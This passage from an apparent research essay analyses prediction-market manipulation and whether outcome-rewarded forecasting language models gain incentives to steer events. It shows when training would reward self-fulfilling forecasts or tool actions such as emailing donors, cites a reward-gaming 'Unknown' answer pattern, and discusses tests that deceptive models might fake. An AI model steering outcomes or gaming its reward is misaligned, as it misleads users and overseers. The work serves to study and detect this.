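Polymarket settles disputes by a vote among holders of a separate token, UMA. In March 2025, *The Block* reported that Polymarket had accused a large UMA holder of hijacking the result of a bet, in what the company called an unprecedented attack. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on settling such markets securely, cites that report and a July 2025 *Wired* story about a revolt by Polymarket users over a bet on whether Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit. Disputes like that can arise without an attacker, because vague wording lets the voters choose the winner.

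### What US exchanges and regulators have done

The exchange Kalshi announced two disciplinary cases on 25 February 2026. According to JD Supra's *Prediction Market Surveillance*, this was the first time a federally regulated US exchange had punished a participant for alleged manipulation related to an event contract. Kalshi alleged that the traders either knew the outcome before they traded or could control it. Knowing an outcome and controlling it are very different for anyone who wants to learn from the price, but Kalshi treated both as misuse of nonpublic information.

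In August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these exchanges, brought a case of its own over manipulative conduct in event contracts. Foley & Lardner's *CFTC Enforcement Brings Another Event Contracts Case* (2026) notes that the exchange itself had detected and investigated the trading before referring it to the agency.

US law also allows exchanges to list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". In March 2026 CFTC staff advised exchanges to look closely at certain sports contracts, including those that depend on an injury or, in words quoted by InGame, "the action of a single individual or a small group of individuals", such as a referee's decision. In September the CFTC gave a similar warning about "mention" contracts, which pay if someone says a particular word, and about bets on whether a person will meet someone or attend an event.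 Platforms must address the risk of manipulation before they list such contracts, according to Law360's *CFTC Warns Prediction Platforms Of 'Mention Market' Risks*.

Regulators single out these contracts because manipulating them can bring a profit for very little effort. A speaker can raise the event's probability to 100% by saying a single word, so even a small bet may make doing so worthwhile. Changing the winner of a national election is far harder.

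On 4 December 2026, the CFTC approved a separate rule on contracts involving terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or illegal conduct. The CFTC first decides whether a contract involves one of these activities and then whether it is against the public interest. If both are true, exchanges can't list it. CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) reports that the second step weighs benefits such as hedging against the risks of manipulation and inside information. The rule treats bets on individual actions within a game as riskier than bets on broad sports results. It takes effect 60 days after official publication.

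The rule is narrower than a ban that the CFTC proposed in 2024 and has since withdrawn. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, explains that a contract "involves" a listed activity only if an event in that activity determines how the contract settles. A bet on which words a chief executive will use is therefore unlikely to face this test, so the general requirement about manipulation has to cover it instead.

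Regulators are also trying to raise the chance of catching manipulators. Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities from 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*).

### Is manipulation rare because it is costly and visible?

Defenders of prediction markets argue that manipulation seldom succeeds because manipulators have to risk money, other traders can see odd prices, and exchanges keep records. Dai and colleagues cite research that supports this view. In theory, a manipulator can even make prices more accurate, because better-informed traders can profit by correcting wrong prices. Past attempts to move prices in political betting markets had only brief effects.

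But that research concerns traders who moved the price, and the correction it describes doesn't work against someone who changes the event's probability. If a rich supporter pushes a candidate's price from 50 to 70 cents for no good reason, informed traders profit by selling. If someone raises a fundraising drive's actual chance of success from 50% to 70%, the right price is 70 cents, and anyone who sells at 60 loses money on average.

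Even the evidence that prices resist manipulation has limits. Some earlier markets restricted manipulators by capping how much each person could bet. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026), a simulation study, cites research suggesting that traders with enough money can keep a price wrong for a meaningful time. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers who merely suspected manipulation relied too little on market prices and chose worse policies as a result.

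Manipulation is costly for some events but not for others, and the money at stake is growing quickly. Combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. Polymarket records every bet on a public blockchain, but that didn't prevent the Bitcoin trades, which went on for months. The platform changed its rule only after outside researchers had published their analysis. The known cases don't show how common manipulation is, because they don't include successful manipulators who leave no pattern.

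### From traders to machine predictors

The Bitcoin case is good evidence that when a cheap action decides a bet, some people will find it and repeat it. It is much weaker evidence about a forecasting model. The traders presumably understood what they were doing, chose how much to bet, and could place orders in the market that settled the contract. A model that only reports probabilities has a fixed stake in each question and may have no idea that it can affect the answer. (A language model that trades with real money is a trader like any other.)

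A developer can give a forecasting model some of a trader's incentives by accident. Suppose the model's reward is its improvement over the market price m, measured by the difference in Brier loss. If the event's probability is q and the model reports it honestly, the expected reward is

(q − m)².

Subtracting the market's score from the model's gives a model that can influence the event a reason to bring about the outcome the market considers less likely. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a market price of 10 cents. Making it certain to happen would raise the model's reward by 0.81, while making it certain not to happen would raise it by only 0.01. Under the plain Brier score, either would raise the reward by 0.09. When the model has no influence, subtracting the market's score doesn't change which report is best.

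Developers can also borrow the markets' remedies, which apply whether the forecaster is a person or a machine. They can avoid questions that one person can easily settle, and they can score a price forecast against an hour's average instead of the last trade before midnight. The first remedy excludes some questions that users care about, such as what a particular official will announce. Neither changes the training method, so developers can use them even if they don't know whether their model would ever try to influence an event.

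## Do language models trained on real outcomes have this incentive?

Since 2025, several research groups have trained language models to forecast real events, using recorded outcomes to reward accuracy. None of the five main systems gave its model a clear incentive to influence those events during training. Four learned from events that were already over, and the fifth learned from live questions but stored its forecasts until the outcomes arrived. Modest changes to these methods would create the incentive, though its strength would depend on which of the model's answers people saw.

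### How the training works

The developer gives the model a question, such as whether a fundraising drive will reach its target by Friday, often with some recent news. The model writes out its reasoning and ends with a probability. Once the outcome is known, a program computes the reward, usually the negative Brier loss.

Most of these systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. The model answers perhaps four times, and its reasoning and the probability it gives vary because it chooses its words partly at random. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

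Suppose the model gives four different answers about a drive, and nobody outside the laboratory sees them.

| Answer | Advantage if the drive succeeds | Advantage if it fails | Average at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.115 | 0.185 | 0.035 |
| 0.6 | −0.025 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.045 | −0.055 | −0.005 |
| 0.8 | 0.095 | −0.205 | −0.055 |

A single success favours the most overconfident answer, 0.8. Over many drives with an even chance, the honest answer does best.

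Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In this example, the division gives 0.6 and 0.7 higher average advantages than 0.5, even though the drive has only an even chance of success. The four rewards are closer together when the drive succeeds, so dividing by their standard deviation enlarges the advantages more than it does when the drive fails. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *ALPHABET* that in large groups this step can change which probability is best for the model to report.

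In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Benjamin Turtel and colleagues found severe overconfidence in a model trained with the standard method. The model put 39.3% of its forecasts in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, compared with 7.9% when they left out the method's division step. It gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event with Emmanuel Macron. Its forecasts couldn't have affected any of these events, so extreme forecasts alone are poor evidence that a model is steering events.

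### What the models learned from

Turtel and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 past questions from Polymarket, then added 100,000 software-generated questions. They call the training "online" because the model sees each question once, in date order, but the outcomes were already on record. The model gets news headlines and has no tools. Their best version combines seven answers and has a Brier loss of 0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model, 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices.

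Prediction markets supply only a limited number of questions, so Chandak, Goel and colleagues generated about 52,000 from news articles (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025). For a typical question, such as who will become Ukraine's prime minister, the model must supply both a name and a probability. Separate software gives it extracts from a fixed news archive, all published at least a month before the outcome. The resulting model, OpenForecaster8B, got a better Brier-type score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 later questions.

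In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) used 2,113 past Polymarket questions and let the model search the web, read pages and fetch financial data. Filters were meant to remove anything published after the forecast date. Training cut the model's average number of searches from 3.8 to 2.25 and its calibration error from 0.185 to 0.128. Its Brier loss on 265 test questions was 0.254, nearly the same as Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256. Both models did slightly worse than always answering 50%, which would have given a loss of 0.25, but the developers had deliberately chosen questions on which market prices didn't point to a clear answer.

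Ye and colleagues ask their model, AlphaBet, about the same event on several dates as more news becomes available. Their training set has 3,965 event-date pairs from 1,028 past Polymarket events. The model can search and read archived articles and run Python code. Training reduced its Brier loss on later events from 0.731 to 0.626. Dividing the probability equally among the outcomes would give 0.771. These figures aren't comparable with those above because this version of the loss adds up the errors on every possible outcome.

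FutureWorld, built by Han and colleagues, is the exception because its model forecasts outcomes that are not yet known. Each evening the system takes about 500 questions from a pool of 72 websites. It stores the model's forecasts overnight, then updates the model once the outcomes are in. Over eight days, three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated. The training procedure does not include publishing forecasts before the outcomes.

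| System | Reward | Events over before training? | Did anyone act on the forecasts first? | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | Negative Brier loss | Yes | No | Answer only |
| Chandak and colleagues | Correctness plus a Brier-type score | Yes | No | Answer only |
| Afifi and colleagues | One minus Brier loss | Yes | No | Search, read pages, fetch data |
| Ye and colleagues | Negative Brier loss on each date, with penalties for bad formatting | Yes | No | Search and read an archive, run Python |
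| Han and colleagues | Negative Brier loss | No | No publication step | Search the web |

In the first four systems, even a model with unlimited tools couldn't have changed the outcomes, because the events were already over. A FutureWorld model could in principle affect a live event through its searches, but a web search won't change whether the temperature in Dallas peaks at 84 or 85°F, one of the system's example questions.

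A developer can also leave outcomes out of the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a training stage in which a second language model grades the forecaster's searches, evidence and reasoning without being given the outcomes. This stage reduced the Brier loss on 126 Polymarket questions from 0.162 to 0.147. A forecaster trained this way gains no reward by changing an event, though it may gain some by writing whatever the grader scores highly.

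### What happens when answers share an outcome

GRPO scores every answer in a group against the same outcome. If people see one of the answers and react, they change the outcome for the whole group. None of these papers calculates how this affects the incentive, so the calculation here is new.

Suppose the model gives two answers, p₁ and p₂, and the operators publish only p₁. The event then happens with probability f(p₁). On average, the reward for p₁ exceeds the reward for p₂ by

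(p₂ − p₁)(p₁ + p₂ − 2f(p₁)).

This equals (p₂ − f(p₁))² − (p₁ − f(p₁))², the difference between the two squared errors. The event's own uncertainty cancels out, as it did for the two vendors forecasting the same drive, but the published answer can still score better if publishing it moves the event's probability closer to it.

When the two answers are nearly equal, dividing the difference by p₁ − p₂ gives about −2(p₁ − f(p₁)). This is the supervised term, with its sign reversed because it comes from a reward instead of a loss. The influence term is absent, so small adjustments to the forecast move it towards the honest report.

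Larger differences between answers can still reward steering. In the fundraising drive, publishing 1 raises the chance of success to 90%. An unpublished answer of 0.5 then has a squared error of 0.16, while the published answer has a squared error of 0.01. The published answer's error is 0.15 lower, the same advantage it would have if each answer had its own drive. An unpublished answer of 0.9 would still score better, as the rival vendor's did.

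Ye and colleagues prove that subtracting the group's average doesn't change the expected direction of training. Their proof assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the answers, which is true of the past events they use. Publishing an answer that people act on breaks this assumption.

### Which answer do people see?

A model usually can't know which of its answers the operators will publish. If it gives one answer of 1 and three of 0.5, whether it gains from the confident answer depends on what the operators publish.

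| What the operators publish | Chance that the drive succeeds | Average gain of 1 over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at random | 90% or 50% | −0.15 |
| The average, 0.625 | 60% | −0.15 |
| The median, 0.5 | 50% | −0.25 |
| The answer furthest from 0.5 | 90% | 0.15 |

With random publication, the answer of 1 gains 0.15 a quarter of the time and loses 0.25 otherwise. Publishing the average has the same effect because each answer has only a quarter of the weight in the published number.

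The result holds for other straight-line responses too. Let b be the slope of f, let G be the number of answers in a group, and suppose that all but one of the answers equal the honest forecast. If the remaining answer differs from it by d, its average gain over the others is

d²(2b/G − 1).

This is negative for any group of two or more if b is below 1. For the drive, b is 0.8, so GRPO with random publication favours the honest forecast of 0.5, even though publishing a forecast of 1 would give a much lower loss.

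A service that shows users its most confident answer would restore the incentive. Developers could do this unintentionally, perhaps because customers like decisive answers. The rule for choosing which answer to show, which a separate team may write, can therefore determine whether training rewards steering.

### When each answer has its own outcome

The protection also disappears if each answer affects a different event. Suppose a company runs four drives that look identical to the model and publishes one answer for each. Grouping those answers would mean comparing forecasts that had each influenced their own outcome.

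Training then favours an answer of 0.7 over 0.6 by 0.018 and pushes the forecasts towards certainty. If the two answers share one drive and each is equally likely to be the published one, 0.7 does worse by 0.006, so training pushes the forecasts back towards 0.5.

A method that doesn't compare answers to the same question has a similar weakness. Turtel and colleagues got their best results with ReMax, which subtracts a learned estimate of the reward instead of the group's average. If a developer published a single answer to each live question and used an estimate that depended only on the question, the estimate would be the same for 0.6 and 0.7. Subtracting it would therefore not reduce the gain from the lower loss of publishing 0.7. On past events, the choice between GRPO and ReMax makes no such difference.

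Open-ended questions give each answer its own outcome in another way, because the score depends on whether the name the model gives is right. Small models rewarded only for the accuracy of their stated confidence could therefore get a perfect score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence in it.

Chandak and colleagues found similar behaviour when they tried Damani and colleagues' reward, which gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts the Brier loss on the stated confidence. The trained model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Under this reward, an answer with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, scores only 0.01 on average, while "Unknown" with no confidence scores 0. A second point for a correct answer raises that average to 0.11, and adding it cut the share of "Unknown" answers to about 4%.

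The first reward slightly favoured trying, so the model had no incentive to give up. Chandak and colleagues think the reward was too small to give it much reason to explore hard questions. The questions were about real news, but the model affected only its own answers.

### Publishing live forecasts

FutureWorld's developers could create the first condition for steering by putting each evening's forecasts on a public website. Most readers couldn't change the weather in Dallas, but one example question in FutureWorld's separate daily test is which words Google will use on its next earnings call. An executive who read that forecast could determine the answer by saying a word on the call.

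Published forecasts could also reach the model through its searches. Han and colleagues don't block prediction-market sites, so the model can use market prices as evidence. If traders acted on its published forecasts, its searches might later return prices that its own answers had moved. Afifi and colleagues hide market prices during training because their models' forecasts converged towards the prices when the models could see them.

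In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) call for research on self-fulfilling AI forecasts, such as a predicted recession that discourages investors and damages the economy. They also suggest using a model's own later forecast as the correct answer when training it on questions that never get a clear outcome. If the first forecast became news, the later one might echo it. The model could then score well without predicting or changing anything outside its own information.

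*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), concludes that existing evaluations don't establish whether language-model forecasts influence the markets they predict.

### Rewarding trading profit

Turtel and colleagues simulated bets only after training had finished. Their model bought or sold one $1 contract on each of the 1,265 test questions and made $52, compared with $39 for o1. The simulation charged the recorded market price plus one cent, so the bets couldn't change a price or an event.

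Using live profit as the training reward would make influence much more valuable. Suppose a contract on the fundraising drive costs 50 cents. One attempt buys "yes" and publishes a forecast that raises the chance of success to 90%, while another buys "no". On average, the first makes 40 cents and the second loses 40 cents. If a dollar of profit counts as one unit of reward, this 80-cent difference is over five times the 0.15 gain under the Brier score. If every attempt bought "yes", they would all profit equally and GRPO would give none of them an advantage.

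Language models already place real bets. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes Raven-Agent, which estimates a probability, compares it with the market price, proposes a stake and sends the trade to Polymarket. The paper compares rules for sizing bets, including a flat stake of $10, on 59 of the agent's archived decisions. At 50 cents a contract, $10 buys 20 contracts, so raising an event's chance by 40 percentage points would add only $8 to the expected payout. Larger stakes would make influencing the event more worthwhile, as they do for human traders.

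### Tools that can write or send

The tools in these systems mainly gather and analyse information, but other tools, such as email or order placement, could change an event directly. Xu and colleagues warn that when a system has broad permissions, a forecasting error can lead to an unnecessary order or alert. Training with a live reward could also favour such actions when they improve the score.

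Comparing answers within a group doesn't prevent this. Suppose one of four attempts emails a rich donor, which makes the drive succeed, and reports 1. The other three have no information about the email and report 0.5. The first attempt has no loss, while the others each have a loss of 0.25. If the first attempt had sent the email but still reported 0.5, it would have had no advantage over the others. Training therefore favours attempts that both change the event and forecast the change.

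The line between reading and acting isn't always clear. Opening a page adds to its visitor count, which matters if the model is forecasting that count. Python code on an isolated computer can do arithmetic, but with an internet connection it can also send messages. Developers therefore have to check what each tool can reach rather than rely on its name.

### Rewarding several forecasts together

AlphaBet forecasts each event on several dates, and its training objective adds up the scores. But Ye and colleagues give each forecast credit only for its own score. This is true even in the version of the model that keeps a notebook between dates, where a note that improves a later forecast gets no credit for the improvement. Ye and colleagues leave assigning credit across dates to future work.

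Such credit would only encourage more useful notes on past events, but it would increase the reward for steering live ones. Suppose a model forecasts on three dates whether a drive will succeed, and publishes only the first forecast. Reporting 0.5 each time gives a total expected loss of 0.75. Reporting 1 first raises the drive's chance of success to 90%, and the model can then report 0.9 twice, for a total of 0.28. Reporting 1 instead of 0.5 on the first date therefore gains 0.15 if that forecast gets credit only for its own score, and 0.47 if it gets credit for all three.

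In a GRPO group, the extra gain depends on whether the other attempts have access to the published forecast. If they do, they can also switch to 0.9 on the later dates, and the attempt that published 1 then keeps only its advantage of 0.15 from the first date.

### How could a tester detect steering?

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a test. The tester tells a model that people will try to do whatever it says, then asks which experiment they will run next and what the result will be. A model that favours predictable futures may name an unusually simple experiment. The tester then asks again, but says that people will ignore the answer.

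The proposal includes no results, and nobody appears to have published any for a language model trained to forecast. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest telling a model that writing a certain nonsense string would alter its computer in a way that helps it achieve a goal, then checking whether it writes the string. This would test for influence through the hardware rather than through readers.

If a model answered the two versions of a forecasting question differently, that wouldn't prove it was steering the outcome. In the earlier election example, an honest model should report 90% if nobody will read the forecast and 78% if voters will. Only a move to about 70% would suggest that the model was choosing the report with the lowest loss. To tell these cases apart, the tester has to know how readers respond to the forecast.

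An invented event avoids this difficulty because the tester can state the response to the forecast in the question. The fundraising drive works especially well because the honest report is 0.5 whether or not donors see it. If a model reports 0.5 when told the forecast is sealed but something near 0 or 1 when told it is public, it may be steering the outcome. An overconfident model should give extreme answers in both cases.

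The model might also have got the algebra wrong. To check, the tester can ask what the drive's chance would be if the published forecast were 1. If the model correctly answers 90% but still publishes 1, it can work out that its forecast is inaccurate. The tester could also ask for the most accurate forecast and the forecast with the best expected score, to see whether the model can tell them apart.

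Passing such a test would be weak evidence of how a model behaves in real use, because it may treat an invented drive as an algebra exercise and a real one as an ordinary forecasting question. Hubinger and colleagues add that a deceptive model could fake its answers, so these tests can't rule out deception. They also want to run the tests on models that haven't trained on similar questions, because training could teach a model to pass without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

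Real events would provide stronger evidence. A developer could have the model forecast many small fundraising drives, publish a random half of the forecasts, and tell the model beforehand which ones people will see. Comparing the two halves would show whether publication affects the drives' outcomes and whether the model changes its forecasts to exploit that effect. For a rise in the success rate from 50% to 55% to equal two standard errors, each half would need about 800 drives.

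Models with tools need a different test, because a model could report an accurate probability after changing the event. A tester could simulate a donation drive, give the model an email account that reaches only simulated donors, and ask it only for a forecast. In half of the runs, the model's messages would reach the donors. In the other half, the tester would tell the model that the donors had already decided. If the model writes to donors much more often when they can still change their minds, and then raises its forecast, it is probably using the tool to make its prediction come true.
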